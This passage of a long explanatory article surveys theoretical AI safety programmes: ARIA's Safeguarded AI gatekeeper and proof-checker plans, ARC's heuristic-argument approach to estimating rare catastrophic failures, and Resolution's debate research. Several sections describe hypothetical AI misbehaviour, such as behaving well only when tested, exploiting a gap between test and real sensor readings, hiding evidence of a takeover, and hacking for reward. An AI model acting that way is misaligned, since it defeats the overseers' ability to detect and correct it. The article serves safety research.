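Goldwasser's early work with Silvio Micali shows how a definition can rule out designs. They called an encryption scheme secure if an efficient attacker who sees the encrypted message learns nothing useful about the original. By this definition, no public-key scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can be secure, because an attacker who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and compare. Designers therefore knew they had to add randomness. RESI hopes for similar impossibility results about AI, and the obfuscated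 arguments problem is already close to one. Debate remains possible in principle, but the problem rules out designs that ignore it.

RESI also wants to know whether guarantees survive "composition", meaning whether a system that combines several models, software tools and people is safe if its parts are. It plans to test promising designs in real systems. Its first working groups may cover verification, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and law.

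Unlike AISI, RESI makes timing part of its case. It says there is a "limited window" in which people are still deciding the basic architecture of superintelligence and the norms around it. It also says safety mechanisms will become harder to add as AI spreads through medicine, finance and defence. RESI does not say how long the window is. A short window is a reason to start this work immediately if it can finish in time, but a reason to fund faster work if it can't.

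RESI begins its answer to whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be". It argues that cryptography advanced quickly once the right people were asking the right questions, and that early definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems before the theory is complete. It also plans to use AI agents throughout to suggest ideas, attack definitions, and write and check proofs, which fits Jurkovic's advice to theorists.

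If the experience of Lorell's group is a guide, however, AI agents will help RESI least with the first step, finding good definitions, and everything else in RESI's model depends on that step. Cryptographers also had time to find out which of their assumptions were sound. RESI points out that their inventions have withstood decades of attack, but if the window is as limited as RESI says, nobody will be able to test a definition of safe superintelligence for nearly that long before relying on it.

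## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed course in November 2025

When Goldwasser founded RESI, ARIA had already been funding work on safety proofs for two years. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million, more than twice the total for the Alignment Project, which ARIA also supports. ARIA wanted proofs about a particular AI doing a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, whereas RESI hopes to define safety for superintelligence in general.

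ARIA did not expect quick results. In *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, it described its focus as fundamental research that could open up new approaches to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years. The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), allowed up to 15 years for its most ambitious goal.

### How a gatekeeper would work

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with Dalrymple as first author, describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

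Dalrymple combined these into what he called a "gatekeeper". Human experts would write the world model and the specification with help from roughly human-level AI systems, and people would review every change. A more powerful AI, perhaps far beyond human ability, would then train a controller for the task and search for a proof that the controller was safe. A separate program would check the proof, and the controller would be used only if the proof passed.

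The AI would deliver its proof as a "proof certificate", an answer with enough supporting information that a very simple program can confirm it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Safety proofs are much longer, but checking them is still far easier than finding them. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, as long as the checker is small enough to verify thoroughly.

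Like RESI's founders, Dalrymple thought that tests could not give this kind of assurance, whereas a proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions. One of his examples of a specification, in simplified form, is

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not if the AI did nothing) < 1/10,000

Calculating this probability requires the world model to predict what would happen in both cases. As the specification is worded, an AI that could have prevented a blackout but let it happen would pass, because the people affected would have suffered anyway.

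It may be too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network always behaves safely, so Dalrymple's plan included an option to run the verifier while the system operates. Before each action, the verifier checks that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

Dalrymple's larger hope was that countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees while they built up defences against "rogue AIs". In his simplified game-theoretic model, whether they would keep to the agreement depended on how long they had to wait and how much they earned meanwhile. He aimed for a wait of under 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value unrestricted AI could produce.

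### What a proof about a firewall would establish

Suppose a water company puts a firewall between its pump controller and the internet. The firewall receives packets, small units of data that each carry a source address and a port number, and must enforce this rule:

for every packet p, if the firewall forwards p, then source(p) is in A

where A is a list of approved addresses. The program has three steps:

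1. Drop p if its port number is not 502.
2. Drop p if source(p) is not in A.
3. Forward p.

The proof is short. The program forwards a packet only at step 3, a packet reaches step 3 only if it survives step 2, and it survives step 2 only if its source is in A. This covers all 2⁴⁸ combinations (about 281 trillion) of 32-bit address and 16-bit port number without running the program. Testing them all at a million a second would take almost nine years.

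If a programmer then lets packets marked "urgent" skip step 2, the proof no longer works, and a good verifier would produce an urgent packet from an unapproved address as a counterexample. Random tests might not include such a packet.

Even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the firewall will work as intended. Attackers can forge the source address in a packet or take over an approved computer. The rule doesn't require the firewall to forward anything, so a firewall that drops every packet satisfies it. The proof also covers only the program as written, and a faulty compiler or chip may make it behave differently. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, acknowledges these kinds of gap: a specification may be incomplete, the assumed threats may leave out real attacks, and trusted components may fail.

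An electricity grid is much harder, because its world model has to describe weather, demand, ageing equipment and the behaviour of engineers. If the model treats two kinds of failure as independent when one storm can cause both, the grid may be unsafe even if the proof is valid.

### The original budget

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. TA1 would build the tools, including a mathematical language for world models and the software to check proofs. TA2 would do the machine learning, adapting frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers. TA3 would test the results in industries such as energy, transport and healthcare.

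ARIA's 2025 *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals offered £14.2 million for TA1's software and interfaces. Its 2024 *Safeguarded AI* web page listed £3.4 million for social and legal research. The 2024 *Safeguarded AI* call for TA3 offered £5.4 million at first, with a second phase of about £8.4 million planned.

| Part of the programme | Amount announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory | unknown | 15 of 22 projects active in August 2026 |
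| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software and interfaces | £14.2 million | Continued, with a wider scope |
| TA1.4, social and legal research | £3.4 million | Continued |
| TA2 Phase 1, planning grants | £1 million | A handful of teams received grants |
| TA2 Phase 2, one organisation | £18 million | Cancelled in 2025 |
| TA3 Phase 1, pilot projects | £5.4 million | Continued to their scheduled end |
| TA3 Phase 2, full products | £8.4 million | Cancelled |
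| Cybersecurity (new in 2026) | £20 million | Still open to applicants in December 2026 |

The original calls add up to about £50 million, which leaves less than £9 million for theory and everything else.

TA2 was the largest single award and had the strictest conditions. ARIA believed that successful TA2 research would also make AI easier to misuse, so it wanted one British non-profit to do all the work in secret, with first-class security and a board whose only duty was to the public. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the £18 million award, also required applicants to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. Dalrymple had wondered in 2024 whether strong enough applicants existed in the UK or would move there.

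### Stopping the £18 million award

In April 2025 ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months planning the TA2 organisation. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), warned that ARIA might fund nobody in the second phase. ARIA was already asking what its £18 million would add, since the call required applicants to predict in their full proposals how much AI would improve at the relevant tasks through their own work and how much through general progress.

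General AI progress was faster than Dalrymple had expected. In the 28 November 2025 interview announcing the change, ARIA quoted him as saying that a dedicated machine learning team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it would develop were likely to "come online soon by default". A colleague suggested stopping, and ARIA's chief executive agreed during a call.

ARIA probably made the decision about two months before the announcement. Dalrymple recalled that applications were close to closing when ARIA decided, and the deadline in the call was 1 October. Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their forecast dates later around that time, but Dalrymple was comparing new models with what he had expected when he designed the programme.

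MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought the work would finish too late, whereas Dalrymple expected AI companies to do much of TA2's work first. That weakened the case for funding TA2. For example, if there is a 20% chance that frontier models will learn to find the necessary proofs by 2027 without ARIA's help, the TA2 award can raise the chance of success by at most 80 percentage points. If that chance is 90%, the award can add at most 10 points. The same progress in AI made TA1's proof checker more likely to be useful, because the checker needs an AI that can find proofs for it to check. In this example, its chance of being useful without the TA2 award rises from 20% to 90%.

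ARIA's conditions may also have left too few suitable applicants. Dalrymple knew the teams with planning grants but had not seen all the final proposals when he concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of them. His stated reason was that the work was becoming less valuable. ARIA then spent the money on something else instead of relaxing the conditions, which supports his account.

Stopping then also caused unusually little disruption. Applicants lost months of work on proposals of 30 to 50 pages, but nobody had yet founded the organisation or hired its staff. If ARIA had made the award, it would have faced the same choice a few months later with a new institution depending on it, and would have had the usual reasons not to change course.

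### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA widened TA1 at the same time. The tools had been for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but would now also cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Many of those connections now run over the public internet.

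He gave ARIA two reasons for the new targets. The first was that AI would transform society sooner than he had thought. The programme therefore needed to have an effect sooner, and people can test and improve information technology much faster than physical infrastructure. The second was that AI systems were becoming able to do long research projects on their own, and people would need tools to oversee that research. AI systems should also be able to extend those tools.

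The first reason is an ordinary response to shorter timelines. The second is closer to Nesov's argument, because it makes the theory more valuable as AI takes over more research. Proof checking would help with part of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, since a sound checker rejects any false step, however many proofs an AI writes. People would still have to judge whether the AI had proved the right thing. Ammann accepts this in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so one part of TA1 is building ways for a small human team to examine those.

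Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train their next models with the tools, which ARIA would release openly. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This training would make the models better at proofs and the tools more useful. The plan to release the tools openly is a large change from TA2, whose researchers would have kept similar capabilities secret.

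### The programme in 2026

ARIA next dropped TA3's second phase for physical systems, according to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, though the pilot projects could finish and a few might get extensions. ARIA had originally wanted TA3 to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chat service. This plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous models openly available. ARIA now considered that assumption false and moved TA3 towards cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent.

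Two years earlier ARIA had deliberately left verified software out of TA3. It considered such software a good fit for a simpler gatekeeper, but its mission is to change what people believe is possible, and AI researchers already believed software could be verified. By 2026 ARIA had made verified software the first target. The open question was how much labour verification would take. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA hopes that AI will greatly reduce this labour, and cited a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues in which language models produced verified programs for 82% of specifications in the language Dafny, though only 27% in Lean.

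The programme's leadership changed too. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, became director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led an American military research programme on verified software. That programme's verified components had withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Fisher's experience may have made cybersecurity a more natural choice, but Dalrymple was proposing the firewall before she took over.

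In May 2026 Ammann published the second thesis, which confirmed that the £18 million had moved to TA1. That month ARIA also opened the £20 million cybersecurity call. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build software with machine-checked security proofs, and one "red team" to attack what they built. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for choosing a harder target. At the rate seL4 was verified, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks, so the teams will achieve little without AI. The short cycles also let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. If METR's time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, that is about one doubling every two cycles.

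The first projects were due to start in September, and all are due to finish by the end of November 2027. ARIA's *Funding* shows the call still open in late November 2026, with applications reviewed every quarter. ARIA had not announced the first-round winners by early December, according to the funding page of its *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA still gives £59 million as the programme's total, but the £18 million for TA1, the £20 million for cybersecurity and the earlier calls that ARIA kept add up to £62 million, before counting any of the original theory projects. Some of the £18 million may be paying for cybersecurity, or the earlier calls may have cost less than ARIA announced. Either way, the figures don't show whether theory's share of the budget rose or fell.

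### Whether the aim survived

ARIA told its TA1 researchers that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change, and that the core mission, "building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI", was the same. Dalrymple's original mission was much larger, with the toolkit serving as a means of persuading the world to use frontier AI only behind gatekeepers until superhuman AI was safe to release. Ammann now considers timely international agreement to do this less likely, and has made society's resilience the programme's main goal.

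Part of the old aim remains, because Dalrymple also wanted to strengthen society against dangerous AI. But he expected the defences to be built while countries kept their most powerful systems contained, and ARIA is now preparing for a world in which countries don't contain them. A verified firewall makes an attack by an AI harder, whoever controls that AI, but does not make the AI itself safe. ARIA has also postponed the harder scientific problem of modelling the physical world well enough to prove things about it. Ammann still wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in 2027.

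The programme's theory work has changed least. Like Dalrymple, Ammann wants a common language that can express many kinds of mathematical model and handle both known and unknown probabilities. She calls TA1's work "long-horizon technical bets". In August 2026, ARIA's project list for *Safeguarded AI* included 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. One of the seven was Kosoy's, so ARIA may no longer fund her. ARIA doesn't say why the projects closed, and some may simply have finished.

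Most of the programme passes Jurkovic's test, which is that a new reason for research should change the research. ARIA cancelled its largest award, replaced the planned applications and began designing its software for large numbers of AI agents. The result is less clear for the theory projects, which kept their contracts and objectives. Inertia is one possible explanation. Another is that Dalrymple had always intended AI systems to use the proof language and checker, and faster AI progress meant they would do so sooner.

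The cancellation left some practical gaps. The TA2 organisation was going to approve the requirements for TA1's software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. Ammann lists maintenance among the programme's open questions, along with how much AI can help. The checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but she thinks how much useful work people can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme therefore has to keep checking whether alignment methods developed elsewhere continue to work, and whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

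## Why Paul Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center in 2026

ARIA's assumption that frontier models will stay steerable could prove wrong. Paul Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes "broadly superhuman". In summer 2026 he went back to running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group in Berkeley, because he thinks its research is the best single backup plan if those methods fail.

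Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after running OpenAI's language model alignment team. METR's *Paul Christiano* credits him with leading early research on training AI from human preferences. He later became technical lead of the US AI Safety Institute and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body he still advises. According to a commenter on his announcement, by September he had also joined the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, so he does not spend all of his time on ARC.

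### From hidden knowledge to rare failures

ARC's best-known early problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to get an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI helps prevent bank robberies by predicting what a security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may correctly predict a normal picture even though its internal model of the world includes the burglar. ARC ran prize contests for ideas on how to solve the problem. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025 recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that the problem had made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on existing models.

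The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then took up a more measurable question. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about how to estimate the probability that an AI will do something catastrophic without first finding an input that makes it do so. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described experiments in which methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks, where it could hope to prove things.

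ARC had a second team, ARC Evals, which tested what AI systems could do. That team became METR, the organisation that measures AI's time horizons, and ARC kept only the theorists. ARC paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024. In August 2025 it listed five full-time researchers, with Hilton as president. Its four outside collaborators included Andrea Lincoln, who also advised AISI's Alignment Project.

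### Who paid for it

Tax filings show that half of ARC's spending in 2024 was a single grant to METR, its former evaluations team. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* puts ARC's expenses that year at $9.1 million, and Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists a grant of $4,553,935 to METR for a "program spin-off". Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but Grantable's figures place it in 2024. ARC spent about $4.5 million on everything else that year. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, three times as much, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

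| Year | ARC's expenses | Grants on public record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $153,352 | none found |
| 2022 | $1.4 million | Open Philanthropy, $265,000 and $1,250,000 |
| 2023 | $6,272,135 | none found |
| 2024 | $9,054,183, including $4,553,935 to METR | SFF, $197,000 |
| 2025 | unknown | none found |

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists only the two grants from 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* shows that the larger one was meant to last two years. The two grants total about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. When it made the first grant, Open Philanthropy described ARC as developing strategies that industry could adopt immediately and scale up later. By that description, ARC's work was not slow to pay off, though it became more theoretical after the evaluators left.

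The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave ARC about 1% of a $19 million round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. ARC does not appear in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers most of that year's awards but does not show who applied. SFF still supported theory that year, recommending $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research and $258,000 for John Wentworth's.

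Other donors must have paid for most of ARC's work. The public grants total $1.7 million, but Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center* reports revenue of $4.5 million in 2022 alone. ARC ended 2024 with $3.7 million in assets, half as much as a year earlier. That was enough for about ten months at its 2024 rate of spending, not counting the METR grant. Christiano now expects ARC to grow rapidly, but no public record shows who is paying for the growth.

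### Why a surprising result should have an explanation

ARC's programme is based on a belief about mathematics that it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a calculation gives a surprising result, there should be a reason, and in the right formal language the reason should not be much longer than the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why his colleagues often feel sure of things they have not proved. They believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π, because they see no reason for one digit to be more common than another.

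A heuristic argument turns this kind of reasoning into a numerical estimate. Take pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability of about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and that of n + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability of about 1/(ln n)². The expected number of pairs below N is then roughly

N / (ln N)²

which grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians find this convincing without a proof, although the independence assumption is not quite right. If n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Anyone who notices this can correct the estimate and keep the rest of the argument.

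ARC wants arguments of this kind about neural networks. Christiano points out that anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists. ARC is also betting that finding it takes not much more effort than training the network did, and he gives that less than even odds. His main evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and then explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds the behaviour of neural networks, so perhaps it could find the explanations too.

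People would not need to understand these explanations, because a program would use them to calculate the answers. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network. Most interpretability research aims at a partial account that a person can follow, and AI companies have been moving away from complete ones.

### Competing with sampling

The obvious way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to do at least as well by analysing the network. Its matching sampling principle is the claim that this is always possible.

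In the principle, θ stands for the network's parameters and M(c, x) for its output, where x is a random input and c is a random "context" that selects a question about the network. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π of about the same length as θ or shorter, such that G takes no longer than sampling would and

average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − E(M(c, x))]² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var(M(c, x))

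where the expectation E and the variance Var are over x. ARC added c because its first version had a loophole. If there was only one question, π could simply contain the answer, and G could copy it. To answer random questions, π has to describe the network.

G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define exactly. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate counts only the hundred inputs checked, so it is 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, until there is an explanation for why other inputs would also give 1. This rule makes sense for an AI that may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it,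 though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

ARC expects the largest gains for rare events. People may use an AI billions of times, so developers need to confirm catastrophe rates far below one in a million. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the AI's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is

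10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe, or about 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each of the three conditions separately. A million runs per condition would take three seconds in total, but would find each condition only about once, which gives a very rough estimate. A hundred million runs per condition would take five minutes in total and reduce the error on each estimate to about 10%.

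The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden plan leads the AI to meet all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation therefore has to show both how often each part of the network misbehaves and that the parts do not work together to cause a catastrophe.

So far ARC's successes are mostly with random objects. In 2025 it found a method that matches sampling at estimating the volume of space that satisfies a set of random linear conditions, and extended it to some related problems. It then moved to multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. Its method for these networks starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations, and uses them to estimate the same statistics for each layer in turn,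 up to the output. This method beats sampling in experiments, and in 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on it.

### From training to a safety estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal view by the physicist Mike Winer, describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. A program would monitor an AI's training, record each new piece of structure as it formed, and turn these records into the explanation π. The estimator would use π and a description of the inputs the AI will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the AI to reduce that probability, without needing to see the AI fail.

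ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. If an AI's weights were scrambled like this, an explanation might have to come from the training process. ARC hopes that building the explanation would take no more compute than training, so the total would at most double. But ARC would need access to the training process from the start. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wondered what would happen if a company was still adapting a base model trained years earlier. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

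ARC has not yet worked out several steps in this plan, including how to handle the structure that training creates. A random network has very little structure to explain, so ARC's estimator for random networks needs no explanation. ARC has made progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. But Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

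Another gap is that ARC's results assume inputs from a known mathematical distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of real data, such as the questions people will ask a chatbot. Winer proposes learning about the world from samples but analysing the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to fool people. In a simple case, if researchers know that the inputs follow a bell curve, they could use samples to estimate its centre, then calculate the model's average output from that curve. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

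ARC has also done little recent work on what the AI should be aligned to. The plan needs a mathematical function, which can be very slow to compute, that scores outcomes as good or bad. This function must distinguish making the world better from making people think it is better. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test its ideas about it for years. ARC would also like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, as in the tampered-camera example, but nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture.

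Some of this work could be divided among many researchers. Winer thinks ARC could ask one academic to extend its estimators to transformers and another to extend them to systems from physics, much as AISI hoped to divide up the theory of debate. Outsiders cannot yet take on the real-data problem because it requires too much background.

### Christiano's estimates

Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds: studying how training shapes a model's behaviour, preventing harmful actions, and detecting misalignment. He supports all three, but he expects methods of the same kind to fail together. For example, if all very capable models learn to pursue whatever training rewards, adjusting the details of training will not help. Monitoring may fail once people can no longer recognise a harmful action even when an AI points it out. Researchers can also detect misalignment without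 learning how to fix it.

If these methods break down, he expects people to have months or years, rather than decades, to find another approach, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. He expects that period to be chaotic, because people will be busy with immediate threats and AI may still be producing poor conceptual work that looks good. Nesov gives a similar reason for doing theory before a handover. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible.

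Christiano also doubts that waiting for existing methods to fail would teach researchers much about how to replace them. He thinks a model that hacks into another company's systems to earn reward differs mainly in capability from one that would try to take over a government.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Overall, he expects the next few years of its work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Let r be the risk if ARC succeeds. If the risk stays at 20% when ARC fails, then

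0.1 × r + 0.9 × 20% = 19.6%

so r is 16%. Success would therefore remove at most about a fifth of the risk. "At most" is needed because Christiano's total also includes smaller benefits that do not depend on full success.

The estimate of a fifth excludes what would have happened without ARC, which may be why it seems low for a result that Christiano says would be transformative. For example, if success would halve the risk, but AI systems or other researchers would have found the same methods in time anyway in six cases out of ten, ARC's net contribution would be 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth. Christiano does not break his estimate down this way, so other combinations are possible.

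He accepts that failure is the most likely outcome, but argues that the field should make more gambles of this quality. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

### A hedge against hard alignment

Ryan Kidd supported PIBBSS partly in case AGI arrived late. Christiano is hedging against alignment being hard, and his hedge could help even if AI arrives early. Shorter timelines do not by themselves reduce the 20–30% chance that ARC's methods will be needed, but they do reduce the chance that ARC will finish in time. If that chance fell from 10% to 5%, the expected benefit would halve, from 0.4 percentage points to 0.2. The fifteen-year programme in the earlier example lost more, five-sixths of its value.

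Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, by about the middle of 2027. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does. He does not commit ARC to closing, so this is not quite a stopping rule, but MIRI and ARIA published nothing as specific when their programmes began. He made these estimates as a researcher recruiting staff, and they do not show that ARC's donors used similar ones to decide how much to give.

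### Objections

Christiano gives one of the main arguments against working at ARC. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but people might apply them badly and lose control anyway. He thinks this risk is large enough that most technical people should work on reducing it by default. The argument for working at ARC is that few others are working on an alternative to existing methods.

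One commenter thought that 70–80% was far too high and that no method in use had any prospect of scaling to superintelligence. The commenter said that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely connected with good behaviour. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over, and that he counted adjustments to reinforcement learning as an existing method. If the commenter is right, ARC's backup plan is more likely to be needed than Christiano thinks, but that doesn't improve its chance of success.

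*Where did D go* (2026) points out that ARC's motivating plan includes a search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, but its mathematical principle covers only inputs from a fixed, uniform distribution. An AI could exploit this gap. For example, if test equipment reports sensor readings to three significant figures and real equipment reports four, an AI could behave well until it sees a reading with four. ARC accepts that accuracy on questions chosen by an adversary is too much to ask for, but a good explanation might still reveal the harmful mechanism without anyone having to trigger it, which ordinary safety training cannot do.

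Another commenter doubted that ARC could find alignment by looking inside a model, because whether an action serves people depends on what they meant and on the situation, which no analysis of the weights will settle. Christiano's replies suggest a way around part of this problem. If a chess program stopped trying to win, the estimator would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning, though it would never report that the program had stopped trying. Similarly, developers could ask how likely it is that an investigation would find something terribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if the AI began a takeover. This method would still miss an AI that could hide the evidence from every possible investigation, and Christiano admits that his answer to that case is incomplete.

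Matolcsi made the most detailed criticism in 2025, after leaving ARC. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events, so an explanation of its behavior must take some facts as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to can't be used to check whether the model does. Matolcsi knew of no way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

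Matolcsi also worried about wasted effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program rewarded for good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network responsible for deceiving people.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers. It aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take as given only facts about data from outside, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to store, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a program that looks for simple facts would not assume it. The explanation would cover the structure a model has learned, and the estimator would handle unimportant details as time allowed. Christiano conceded that this makes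 the early steps more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked him but no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to respond.

Hilton had given a less ambitious answer to the same criticism in 2025. He thought the strongest argument for ARC's work was that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if it worked on neural networks, even if the full plan failed. After more discussion, he agreed that no realistic use of such a theory in alignment could avoid the problem of facts that come from data.

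Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at roughly zero, while people at ARC usually said 10–20%. Matolcsi also said that, given the stakes, any higher number would have been a reason to stay, so the near-zero estimate is hard to take literally. A 1% chance would still cut the benefit in Christiano's example from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.04.

Matolcsi also said it would be very impressive if a single method could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC has released a collection of such networks, called AlgZoo. One commenter claimed to have worked out the exact accuracy of several of them, including one with 432 parameters, but has kept the code private. Christiano said that explaining the collection would be a huge milestone, and that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks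 in it.

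## Resolution and the $160 million bet on automated theory

ARC is hiring one person to automate its research. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus founded a whole organisation to automate such research, first called Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is about eleven times what the funder gave MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

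The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions concern growth, so Resolution could meet them even if its research was going badly. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while AISI's Alignment Project took 29 weeks from launch to awards. Talks must have begun by the end of May, before the public launch.

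Resolution set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years in its launch announcement. A handful of research directors will choose their own projects and colleagues, and report to Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist. The base grant is $1.35 million to $2.7 million per planned employee, so much of it is probably for computing, even though Resolution pays well. The founders expect size to help with a problem Thane Ruthenis raised in 2025, that companies may stop selling their strongest models to outsiders. A company is more likely to share such a model with a group that has good security, which one large organisation can afford more easily than several small ones.

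### How a weak judge can check a long computation

Resolution inherits its work on debate from AISI. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the method in 2018. They proved that a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can correctly answer extremely hard questions by watching two perfect debaters.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a calculation takes about a million steps, and a debater called Alice claims to know the result. She must state what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. Her opponent, Bob, says which half contains a mistake. Alice then states what the memory contained at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, only one step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge checks it.

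If Alice's result is wrong, at every stage at least one half must contain an error, so Bob can always lead the judge to a bad step. If it is right, Alice can give the true contents each time, and any step Bob reaches will pass. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation that the judge can check. A hundred rounds would cover about 10³⁰ steps, provided the judge can still read the memory. The procedure lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With a single adviser who supplies a proof, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller.

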